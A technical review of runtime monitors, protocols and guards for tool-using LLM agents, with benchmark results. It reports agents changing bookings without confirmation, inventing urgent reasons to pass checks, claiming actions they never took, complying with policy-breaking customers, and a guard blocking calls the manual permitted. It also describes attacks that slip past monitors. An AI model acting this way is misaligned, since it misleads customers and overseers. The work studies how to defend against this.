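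LeanGuard ties each approval to one exact call. The host program builds a proposal from the action, its arguments, the current state of the relevant data and the details shown to the user. The approval can be used only once, and only for that proposal. If the fare is part of the recorded state and changes while the user is deciding, the approval no longer applies.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that involve a person as a last resort. The guardrail first returns corrective feedback and lets the agent retry a limited number of times. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback so far.

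### Offering only the legal tools

Concordat acts before the model has chosen anything. Sikaroudi defines a protocol as a tuple

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

where S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, s₀ the initial state and F the set of final states. The function δ takes a state and an action and gives the set of possible next states. An action is allowed in a state if δ is defined for that pair. If there are several possible next states, something at run time decides between them, such as the tool's result.

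Developers don't write the tuple themselves. They write a Python class and mark each method with the state in which it is available and the state it leads to. Sikaroudi's example is an agent for refunds:

| State | Available action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | `verify_identity` | verified if the check succeeds, denied if it fails |
| verified | `propose_refund` | awaiting approval |
| awaiting approval | `approve_refund`, which a person decides | refunded or denied |
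| refunded, denied | none | final states |

Concordat accepts a protocol only if it has a final state, final states allow no actions, every allowed action leads to a state, every state is reachable from the start, and a final state is reachable from every state. The last requirement rules out dead ends, although the model may still never reach a final state. Concordat also rejects a subclass that bypasses its parent's protocol, for example by adding an `instant_refund` method that skips the identity check and the approval.

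With each request to the model, Concordat sends only the tools for actions allowed in the current state. It turns off parallel calls so that each call starts from the state the previous one left. If the model calls a tool it wasn't sent, the library returns an error and runs nothing. The model can request a step reserved for a person, but only the application's approver can decide whether it goes ahead.

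In the first live run, withholding tools led the model to treat an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then explained in the system prompt that the list of tools changes, and added the currently allowed actions to every tool result.

For the τ-bench airline test, Concordat used a protocol with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". The agent could use lookup tools in either state, but it could use tools that change the database only in "confirmed". A customer's explicit "yes" moved the session to "confirmed", and any other message moved it back. The test again used the impatient simulated customers.

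| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 50 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 0 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 26 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 0 | 22 of 50 |

The zero violation counts carry little information by themselves, because the same test for a "yes" both unlocks the tools and determines what counts as a violation. It is more informative that the standard agent often broke the rule and that preventing this had little measured effect on tasks passed. Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant (p = 0.17 for Haiku and 0.80 for gpt-4.1), though a test with one domain and two models could have missed a modest drop.

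The prevention came almost entirely from the shorter tool list. In the first series with Haiku, the model tried only once to make a change before getting a "yes".

In 13 of the Haiku runs, the standard agent passed and the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human, while the standard agent made the change without permission. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the Concordat agent's instructions, telling it that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer, and that it should restate the change and ask again. In the next test, which used gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent 11. The model had also changed, so the new instructions may not explain all of the improvement.

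After a customer says "yes", the two-state protocol lets the agent call any database-changing tool, with any arguments, until the customer's next message. An agent with permission to change a seat could therefore cancel the whole reservation. LeanGuard's approvals would prevent this because each covers a single exact call.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

A language model writes a tool call as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks the call before the model has finished its response. One of their rules covers a shop's order details. Before looking up an order, the agent must have identified the customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C applies the rule as follows:

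1. The model writes a tool name and arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any data that the rules mention, such as the order's owner.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver determines whether the trace can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules.
5. If it can, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the call and the model writes another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.

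After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation for the model's next turn. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call Agent-C releases.

Deleting part of a response requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. For their models, Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. Both enforced every rule, but with partial deletion the agent completed more of the shop tasks (42.1% against 36.5%) and used 40% fewer output tokens.

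Agent-C was tested on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. "Compliance" below is the share of runs that followed the policy, and "utility" is the share that followed it and completed the task.

| Model | Tasks | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with it | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
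| GPT-5 | shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

In 17 further shop tasks, customers tried to get the agent to break the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

Higher compliance can raise utility even if the agent finishes no more tasks, because an unguarded agent that does the job but breaks a rule scores nothing. The perfect compliance result also has a weakness. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed` to record a customer's approval, but the model decides when to call it. The trace can therefore contain an approval that the customer never gave, which is the kind of evidence Ferrando warns against.

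Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, steer the model more gently, by changing the probability p(t) of each possible next token t:

- 0, if t can only lead to a forbidden tool or completes a forbidden argument
- p(t) + ηb, if t continues a call that would advance the task
- p(t) otherwise

The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The constant η sets the strength of the push, and b grows each time the agent delays the useful step. MENTOR also checks the finished call, because it treats each argument separately and could otherwise let a forbidden combination through.

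### What the agent does after a refusal

An agent that receives only a refusal often gets stuck. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, blocked 50 calls in a row for lacking a confirmation that the manual did not require for them. The agent kept repeating the same three lookups. In another task, the user asked for business class on a short flight, which the manual allows only for urgent reasons. AgentSpec, a rule-based system, blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and 5 runs ended with no flight.

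Sankar and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps. One version of LeanGuard told the agent only that the call had not run, and another also told it which rule the call had broken and gave a hint.

| | No monitor | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later completed legally | none | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
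| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation reduced pointless retries and recovered about half of the lost task success, although the difference in success between the two versions could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Some agents don't use the help they get. ContrAgent's success in healthcare fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't retry after receiving the message, even though it was free to.

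MENTOR's messages also name a specific call that would be legal. An agent that tries to book a trip too early receives the rule it broke and the exact distance check to run first. Anand and colleagues counted a task as reliable only if all five runs succeeded. On a set of airline tasks, MENTOR raised the estimated share of reliable tasks from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

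A helpful error message can also teach the model to cheat if it names a missing condition that the model can satisfy just by asserting it. In the business-class task, the booking tool's error message mentioned that an urgent reason was necessary, and unguarded agents often invented one. MENTOR suggests economy class instead, and it accepts an urgent reason only if the user's request contained one.

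The monitor could also correct a refused call. Sankar and colleagues took 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong argument and had Lean search for a small change that would make the call comply with the policy. It found one, with a proof, in 88 cases, usually in about 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search only after the conversations had ended, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

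Refusals can't make an agent do something it has left undone. If a rule requires a confirmation after every refund, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding confirmations when the session ends, and records a failure if the agent still sends none. MENTOR doesn't let the agent finish while a duty is open, until the number of calls reaches a limit.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared several strengths of intervention directly. Their agents worked through purchasing projects in which users cancelled steps, reordered them and mentioned finished ones again. With Qwen3-235B, answering without step-by-step reasoning, the share of projects completed without any error was:

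| What the agent received | Share without errors |
|---|---|
| the conversation only | 38% |
| an accurate checklist | 55% |
| an instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| the instruction, plus a gate that refused wrong steps | 98% |

When reasoning was turned on, the instruction and the gate no longer differed significantly. The gate also raised the same model's success on τ²-bench's airline tasks from 39% to 54%, but it made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognize from free text when to act, the gate enforced wrong judgements about the text, and the smaller model did worse with it than with the conversation alone.

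## Protocols with several agents

A two-sided protocol like the one for booking is not enough for a team of agents, because a monitor that checks one agent's messages misses those sent between other agents. The developer can write a global protocol, which names the sender and receiver of every message, then derive a local protocol for each participant by projection. Sikaroudi lists projection as future work for Concordat, whose protocols cover a single agent.

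### Projecting a global protocol

Suppose a planner gives a task to a worker, and a reviewer decides whether the worker's draft is good enough:

```
Planner → Worker: Task.
Worker → Reviewer: Draft.
Reviewer → Worker: {
    Accept. Worker → Planner: Result. end,
    Reject. Worker → Planner: Failure. end }
```

The braces mark a choice that the sender makes. Projection keeps only the messages that a participant sends or receives. The local protocols below use `!` and `?` as before, with the other participant's name in front, so `Worker!Task` means "send Task to the worker".

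| Participant | Local protocol |
|---|---|
| Planner | `Worker!Task. Worker?{Result.end, Failure.end}` |
| Worker | `Planner?Task. Reviewer!Draft. Reviewer?{Accept.Planner!Result.end, Reject.Planner!Failure.end}` |
| Reviewer | `Worker?Draft. Worker!{Accept.end, Reject.end}` |

The planner takes no part in the reviewer's decision, so projection has to merge the planner's two branches. This works because both branches start with a message from the worker, and the planner can identify the branch from that message's label.

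Now suppose the planner has to react to the decision, and the last three lines of the protocol become:

```
Reviewer → Worker: {
    Accept. Planner → Worker: NextTask. end,
    Reject. Planner → Worker: Cancel. end }
```

The planner should send NextTask after an acceptance and Cancel after a rejection, but it receives no message indicating which occurred. If projection allowed the planner to send either message, its monitor would accept NextTask even after a rejection. Bocchi, Chen and colleagues therefore leave the projection of such a protocol undefined in *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*. The developer can repair the protocol by having the planner send the same message in both branches, or by having the reviewer send its decision to the planner as well.

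Missing data causes a similar problem. Suppose the planner gives the worker a spending limit, and the protocol requires the cost stated in the draft to stay within it. The reviewer's monitor receives the cost but never the limit, so it can't check this condition. Bocchi and colleagues accept a global protocol for monitoring only if the sender and the receiver of each message both have every value mentioned in that message's condition. When a type checker has verified all the programs, only the sender needs those values, because the receiver can rely on the sender's code.

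### A monitor at each endpoint

In *Asynchronous Distributed Monitoring for Multiparty Session Enforcement*, Chen, Bocchi and colleagues (2011) gave each participant its own trusted monitor, which is its only gateway to the network. The monitor runs outside the participant's program because the organization that runs the program may not be trustworthy. It checks all incoming and outgoing messages against the local protocol, forwards those that conform and drops the rest.

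These monitors advance at different times. When the planner sends Task, its monitor advances immediately, but the worker's monitor advances only when the message arrives. Until then, their two states don't match any single point in the global protocol. Chen and colleagues account for the difference by treating messages in transit as part of the network's state.

Messages from different senders can also arrive in either order. If the worker and the reviewer each send the planner a report, the planner's monitor has to accept whichever comes first. Chen and colleagues allow such reorderings, but they never let a send move ahead of a receive that precedes it in the protocol, because a worker could then publish a draft before receiving approval.

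Bocchi and colleagues prove four results about this design:

- **Local safety:** a monitored participant's messages follow its local protocol, whatever its code does.
- **Global safety:** if every participant has a monitor, the network satisfies all the local protocols together.
- **Transparency:** monitors don't change the behaviour of participants that already follow their protocols.
- **Session fidelity:** the flow of messages through the network also follows the global protocol.

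The last result, session fidelity, is stronger than global safety. Suppose the reviewer sends Reject and an attacker changes it to Accept in transit. The reviewer's monitor allows sending either label and the worker's monitor allows receiving either, so neither reports a violation, although the two participants are now in different branches of the protocol. The proof of session fidelity excludes this case by assuming that the network delivers messages unaltered. Among language model agents, a similar fault can arise without an attacker if a third agent relays the reviewer's decision incorrectly.

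None of these results guarantees that a session will finish. If the reviewer sends a label that the protocol doesn't contain, its monitor drops the message and the worker waits for a decision that never arrives. In the formal model, the reviewer's program carries on as if it had sent the message.

### Why one merged log misleads

If a single monitor reads every agent's events from one log sorted by time, the order of events doesn't show what each agent knew when it acted, because messages take time to arrive. Suppose the worker may publish a draft only after the reviewer approves it. The log may place the approval before the publication even though the worker published before the approval reached it.

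| Time | Event | Reviewer's events that the worker has news of |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | the worker sends the draft | 0 |
| 10:01 | the reviewer receives the draft | 0 |
| 10:02 | the reviewer approves the draft | 0 |
| 10:03 | the reviewer sends the approval | 0 |
| 10:04 | the worker publishes the draft | 0 |
| 10:05 | the worker receives the approval | 3 |

The log lists the approval before the publication, so a monitor that reads the log reports no violation. But the worker had received nothing from the reviewer when it published. The worker would have had the same information at 10:04 if the reviewer had rejected the draft.

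A merged log can also produce a false violation. Suppose the approval arrives in time, but the reviewer withdraws it a minute before the worker publishes, and the withdrawal reaches the worker a minute after publication. In the log, the publication follows the withdrawal, so the monitor reports a violation even though the worker acted correctly on the messages it had received.

Causal order avoids both errors. One event precedes another in this order if the same agent performed both and performed the first one earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. An agent's decision can depend only on events that precede it in this order. In the table, no chain leads from the approval to the publication.

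A monitor at the worker's endpoint is enough for a direct message like this approval, because the monitor advances only when the approval arrives. The check is harder when other agents relay the information or when several reports arrive out of order.

### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a logic for these cases. Its formulas serve as guards, which are conditions that an agent evaluates when it chooses a branch or decides whether to repeat a loop. A guard can refer to other agents' events only if those events causally precede the decision. Bollig calls such events visible.

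| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x` | the value of variable x at the current event |
| `@A.x` | the value of x at agent A's latest visible event |
| `@A(φ)` | φ was true at agent A's latest visible event |
| `Y φ` | φ was true at the same agent's previous event |
| `φ S ψ` | ψ is or was true at some event of this agent, and φ has been true at every event of this agent since then |

Formulas can also use "and", "or", "not" and ordinary comparisons.

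Bollig's example is a team that reviews code. A test runner and a security agent check a proposed change, called the candidate, and a committer decides whether to merge it. The test runner may report a pass and then find a failure in a later check. The part of the committer's guard that concerns the tests is:

`@TestRunner.candidate = candidate and @TestRunner((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) S status = passed)`

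The first condition requires the test runner's latest visible event to concern the candidate the committer is about to merge. The second requires a pass with no visible failure or restart after it. The guard has two similar conditions for the security agent.

| The test runner's latest visible event | Test conditions |
|---|---|
| none | false |
| pending, for this candidate | false |
| passed, for this candidate | true |
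| further checks in progress after that pass | true |
| failed, after that pass | false |
| passed, for an earlier candidate | false |

A comparison is false if it needs a value from an agent with no visible events, which makes negative guards risky. For example, `not @TestRunner(status = failed)` is true when the committer has heard nothing from the test runner. A guard should therefore require a positive result, as Bollig's does.

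If the test runner has found a failure but its message is still in transit, Bollig's guard allows the merge. A monitor that read a log ordered by sending time would block it. The guard's decision is correct given the information the committer had, but the faulty code still gets merged. For an irreversible action, the developer could have the committer request a final status from the test runner and wait for the response.

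Each agent evaluates its own guards, without a central monitor. The method adapts an earlier one for distributed programs:

1. Each agent keeps a vector clock, which records how many events of every agent are visible to it. It also stores the latest visible values of the formulas and variables that the guards need.
2. Every message carries a copy of the sender's clock and stored values.
3. The receiver compares the two clocks agent by agent. Where the message's count is higher, it copies the count and the values for that agent.
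4. At every event, including a receipt, the agent adds one to its own count, updates its variables and evaluates the formulas again.

In the late approval example, the worker's count for the reviewer is 0 at 10:04, so a guard that requires an approval is false and the worker doesn't publish. The approval message carries a count of 3 and the reviewer's status. After 10:05 the guard is true. An older message that arrives late can't overwrite newer values, because its counts are lower.

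Bollig proves that the value computed for a guard always equals the value defined by the logic, and Lean has checked the proof. The theorem assumes that every message carries the extra data. An outside agent that returns a plain Agent2Agent message would violate this assumption, and so would two agents that communicate through a shared file without reporting it as a message.

The monitoring overhead is small for a team of ordinary size. With four agents and the full merge guard, an update took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds and each message carried 1.2 KB of monitoring data. With artificial guards of 16 conditions, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the data per message from 1.1 to 17.0 KB. The most demanding test, with 8 agents, 128 conditions and 128 variables, needed about 3 milliseconds and 58 KB. These times exclude encoding and sending the messages.

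Bollig also had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, write guarded workflows for two tasks from short descriptions. All six final workflows were correct. In one run, Codex first placed `S` outside the `@` operator, which applied the condition to the deciding agent's history instead of the remote agent's. Codex's own tests exposed the mistake. Neither task required the guard to match a result to a particular candidate.

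### Generating the local programs

These guards extend ZipperGen, a Python framework designed to prevent coordination errors before a run begins. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents the framework. The developer writes one global workflow, and ZipperGen projects it to a program for each participant. The workflow's executions are message sequence charts, which are standard diagrams with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them.

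A workflow contains messages, actions, conditionals and loops. An action can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision. ZipperGen specifies the types of an action's inputs and outputs but does not predict the result. Every conditional and loop has an owner, the one participant that decides which branch to take or whether to continue the loop.

Projection in ZipperGen never fails, because the framework adds the messages that a developer might forget. When a participant owns a decision, its program sends the outcome to every other participant that may act in either branch. In the protocol that could not be projected, the reviewer would own the choice, and ZipperGen would notify both the worker and the planner. The planner could then choose correctly between sending NextTask and Cancel.

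The added messages also let agents determine how long to wait. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, a planner decides whether a plan needs a human review, and an executor carries out the plan in either case. An orchestrator combines the result with the reviewer's critique, if there is one. The executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. Without a message from the planner, the orchestrator couldn't tell whether to wait for a critique.

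Bollig and colleagues prove that the generated programs are deadlock-free, meaning that any partial run can continue to a complete one. The difficult case is a sequence of two steps, since some participants may have begun the second while others are still in the first. Their main lemma shows that the first step can always finish in a way that fits whatever has already happened in the second. The proof assumes that model calls return and loops stop, so it covers only runs that end. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that never return to future work.

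Deadlock freedom also doesn't guarantee safety. In the human review example, the executor carries out the plan while the reviewer is still reading it. The workflow can't get stuck, but the review comes too late to prevent a harmful action. The developer would have to place execution after the review, and projection would then preserve that order.

A model can also write the workflow during a run, and ZipperGen checks the workflow before projecting it. In a small test with arithmetic tasks, GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt in all 10 runs. All 10 ran to completion because the projection guarantees coordination, but it does not guarantee correct arithmetic, and only 6 returned the right number. The other 4 did not handle division by zero as instructed.

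For the planner, worker and reviewer, the responsibilities divide as follows.

| Property | What can ensure it |
|---|---|
| every message has a matching receive, in every branch | projection |
| all participants follow the same branch | projection, with the added messages |
| publication comes after the review | projection, if the workflow puts it there |
| model calls return and loops end | time limits and limits on the number of rounds |
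| an approval concerns the current draft, with no visible withdrawal | a guard in Causal Past Logic |
| an agent from another company follows its local protocol | a monitor at its endpoint |
| the reviewer's judgement of the draft is right | a check of the content itself |

### Checking negotiations between agents

Negotiation is a harder test of message content, because each agent has reasons to mislead the other. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) defined a format for offers, acceptances and refusals sent over Agent2Agent. Its rules require, for example, that turn numbers increase by one and that the deadline never change. If a message breaks a rule, a proxy between the agents returns it to the sender.

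In their main test, Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. An even split therefore achieved only 75% of the best joint value. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with two small Llama models.

| Model | Condition | Agreements | Mean share of best joint value, where agents agreed | Standard deviation |
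|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free text | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format and proxy | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free text | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format and proxy | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

All negotiations in the fixed format ended in agreement even without the proxy. Results varied less with the proxy, but the difference was clear only for the smaller model. Albayaydh and Zhao don't report how many messages the proxy rejected, so its checks may not explain the difference. Labeling errors also account for part of the gap between free text and the fixed format. Two of the three free-text failures with Llama 3.1 were real agreements that the parser missed, one of them because the agent never wrote "ACCEPT".

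The study provides little evidence about conformance among larger groups. In a task where three agents had to divide five jobs, only 1 of 24 runs succeeded, and the versions meant to test the format and the proxy never ran.

An auction with three bidders shows more clearly what a message check can miss. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so each bidder's best strategy was to bid its true value. In all 30 auctions with both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most. The winning bid equalled the bidder's true value every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1. The proxy can't detect this difference, because a bidder's true value appears only in its private prompt. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that the proxy also misses manipulative language in messages that follow all the rules.

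## What monitors have found in agent runs

Monitors have checked thousands of agent runs, most of them recordings from benchmarks. Reported violation rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, largely because the studies checked different rules.

### Two small studies with live agents

In spring 2026, the developer of llmcontract tested three Claude models on the flight booking protocol. Each model attempted ten tasks twice (*Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*). The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

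| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 3 | 15% | 5–36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 3–30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0–16% |

Even the gap between Haiku and Opus could easily be chance (p = 0.23), though the models fall in the order one would expect. The rates also include violations other than unapproved bookings. For example, the protocol allows only one search, so an agent that searched twice would violate it. The host program itself reported PresentOptions and UserApproval, and if it had left one out, the monitor would have recorded a violation by the agent. The study does establish that the monitor works with live models and that some runs violate the protocol.

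The developer's second study covered 90 runs in which the same three models controlled a web browser through the Playwright MCP server. The agent can request a snapshot, a structured description of the page that gives each element a reference. The documentation on PyPI describes two rules based on the server's instructions. An agent should take a snapshot before interacting with a page and then use the snapshot's references. Across all three models, 9% of runs broke the first rule and 29% broke the second.

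Haiku almost always took the snapshot but ignored it 57% of the time. Opus skipped the snapshot 13% of the time but used it properly when it took one. The forum post concludes that larger models take more shortcuts, but that fits only the rule about taking a snapshot. A developer would rank the two models differently depending on the rule, and neither rule is a good measure of harm, since an agent can click the right button without a snapshot.

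### Violations behind passing scores

Benchmarks usually score the outcome, so a run can pass even though the agent broke a rule along the way. τ²-bench, for example, checks the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer against a reference answer. Several groups have re-examined passing runs to check the steps the agent took.

The lowest figure comes from llmcontract. Its developer replayed the runs published with τ²-bench and checked one rule, that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before it changes the database. Of 1,755 passing runs, 11 (0.6%) broke the rule. This is not the rate for all runs, because an agent that makes an unwanted change will often fail the task, and failed runs are not counted.

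Xiao and colleagues got a very different result in September 2026. They replayed 4,464 τ²-bench runs through ContrAgent with 37 rules from the benchmark's shop, airline and telecom policies. Between 97 and 99% of passing runs by Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, broke a single rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

Each model had attempted each task four times. In the table below, the first figure is the share of tasks the model completed in all four attempts, and the second is the share it completed in all four without breaking any rule.

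| Model | Shop | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% → 0% | 36.0% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7, ignoring the rule about text | 59.6% → 59% | 36.0% → 26% | 25.4% → 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% → 46.5% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6% → 13.2% | 26.0% → 14.0% | 17.5% → 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% → 41.2% | 38.0% → 30.0% | 26.3% → 12.3% |

With the rule about text, Claude 3.7 looks like the worst model in every domain. Without it, the model loses almost nothing in the shop tasks and about a quarter of its reliable successes in the other two. (The other models' figures still include the rule, so they could only rise without it.)

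Claude's API allows text and a tool call in one response, and a sentence such as "let me look that up" before a lookup is harmless. Breaking the rule matters more when the agent announces a result before the tool has returned it, but ContrAgent counts both cases the same way.

Other violations in the same data are more concerning. In 46% of its passing telecom runs, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

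Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found that an earlier Claude model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also broke its instructions by sending text alongside tool calls. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions, and GPT-5 mini judges each recorded run against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Across all 140 of the model's runs, AgentPex counted 723 violations, of which 449 were text sent alongside a tool call. GPT-4.1 did this 29 times and o4-mini never did.

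But of the three models, only o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. A company would probably consider those changes worse than hundreds of untidy messages.

In one passing run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find and cancel any duplicates, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex flagged four turns that contained both text and a tool call, and a remark that the new itinerary made more sense, since the policy forbids subjective comments. It also lowered the agent's score for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. That step came from a plan that AgentPex's own model had written for the task, so skipping it isn't clearly a breach of the airline's policy.

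The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 flagged violations from the telecom runs and found no false alarms, but 13 is a small sample. They also acknowledge that AgentPex can count one mistake under two headings.

AgentPex took about 139 seconds to evaluate each run, at a cost of about two cents. ContrAgent takes about 0.6 milliseconds per tool call on the same benchmark, but someone first has to write and review its rules.

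### Why one benchmark yields both 0.6% and 97%

The figures of 0.6% and 97% don't contradict each other. Four differences between the measurements matter.

Xiao and colleagues included only rules that ContrAgent can check using tool names, arguments and the order of calls. That seems to exclude the confirmation rule, because customers confirm in ordinary chat messages, so the two monitors probably had no rules in common.

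The record shows whether a turn contains both text and a tool call, but whether a customer agreed to a change depends on how the labeler reads the message. Labelers miss violations if they are too lenient and report false ones if they are too strict. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that a keyword search of the original τ-bench found no permission before the change in about 40% of the runs that changed the database. Those runs came from older models and included failures, but the gap between 0.6% and 40% is wide enough to suggest that the labeler also has a large effect.

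Violation rates also depend on the model. With ContrAgent's full set of rules, o4-mini broke none in any of its four attempts on 92.1% of the shop tasks, compared with 0% for Claude 3.7. The 97% therefore describes one model's behavior, while llmcontract's 0.6% pools all the passing runs.

τ²-bench's simulated customers mostly cooperate, so an agent has little reason to skip the question. Sikaroudi's pressure test with Concordat showed that impatient customers can give it a reason.

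In these recordings, few passing runs contained an unconfirmed change that llmcontract's labeler could detect, but this doesn't show that agents reliably ask for confirmation when customers are impatient. ContrAgent's figure shows that an agent can ignore an explicit written instruction in nearly every successful run without losing a point. The figure doesn't measure how often this harmed customers.

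### False statements in successful runs

Some violations cannot be detected from the order of an agent's actions. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined newer models on the original τ-bench and called a run a "corrupt success" if it passed despite a procedural fault. They used GPT-5 to judge each run, giving it the policy and the reference answer. A run counted as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

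| Model | Shop: passed | Shop: passed cleanly | Airline: passed | Airline: passed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In the shop tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the ordinary measure but lower when faults were counted.

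Cao and colleagues then read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge in 94 to 95% of them. They read only runs that the judge had flagged, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how many faults the judge missed. A few disagreements came from the benchmark, whose simulated customer sometimes confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to act, and some of these runs passed by accident.

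False statements about policies and data made up 35% of the faults for GPT-5, 55% for Mistral and 65% for Kimi. If an agent miscalculates a refund but then issues the correct amount, all the event labels are in order, so a monitor for the booking protocol would accept the run.

GPT-5 had one recurring fault that a protocol could detect. After the customer confirmed a change, it sometimes wrote that it would make the change but never called the tool. A rule that every confirmation must eventually be followed by the change would remain unsatisfied when the session ended.

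### Attacks flagged and false alarms

The studies so far looked at agents that broke rules on their own. In an attack, the agent may follow its usual routine on the attacker's instructions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, from autumn 2026, replays three collections of recorded runs against five general rules. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or spending money.

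| Collection | Unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

For AgentDojo, "unsafe" means that the attack succeeded. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the number of successful attacks is weak evidence about current models. The monitor's results also varied with the agent. Across the 22 undefended models in AgentDojo's recordings, it flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs.

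A false alarm rate of 29.3% is too high for blocking. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about 2.4% of alarms would be correct at GPT-4o's rates, and a reviewer would read about 41 harmless runs for every attack found. The researchers suggest using the rules to select runs for human review, but even that would take a lot of reviewers' time unless attacks were common.

The cause is mostly that AgentDojo's recorded runs contain no approvals, so the rules only detect risky types of tool. The results for its four groups of tasks reflect this.

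| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Most ordinary banking tasks move money, as banking attacks do. The monitor did well at catching these attacks only because it flagged nearly everything, including ordinary tasks.

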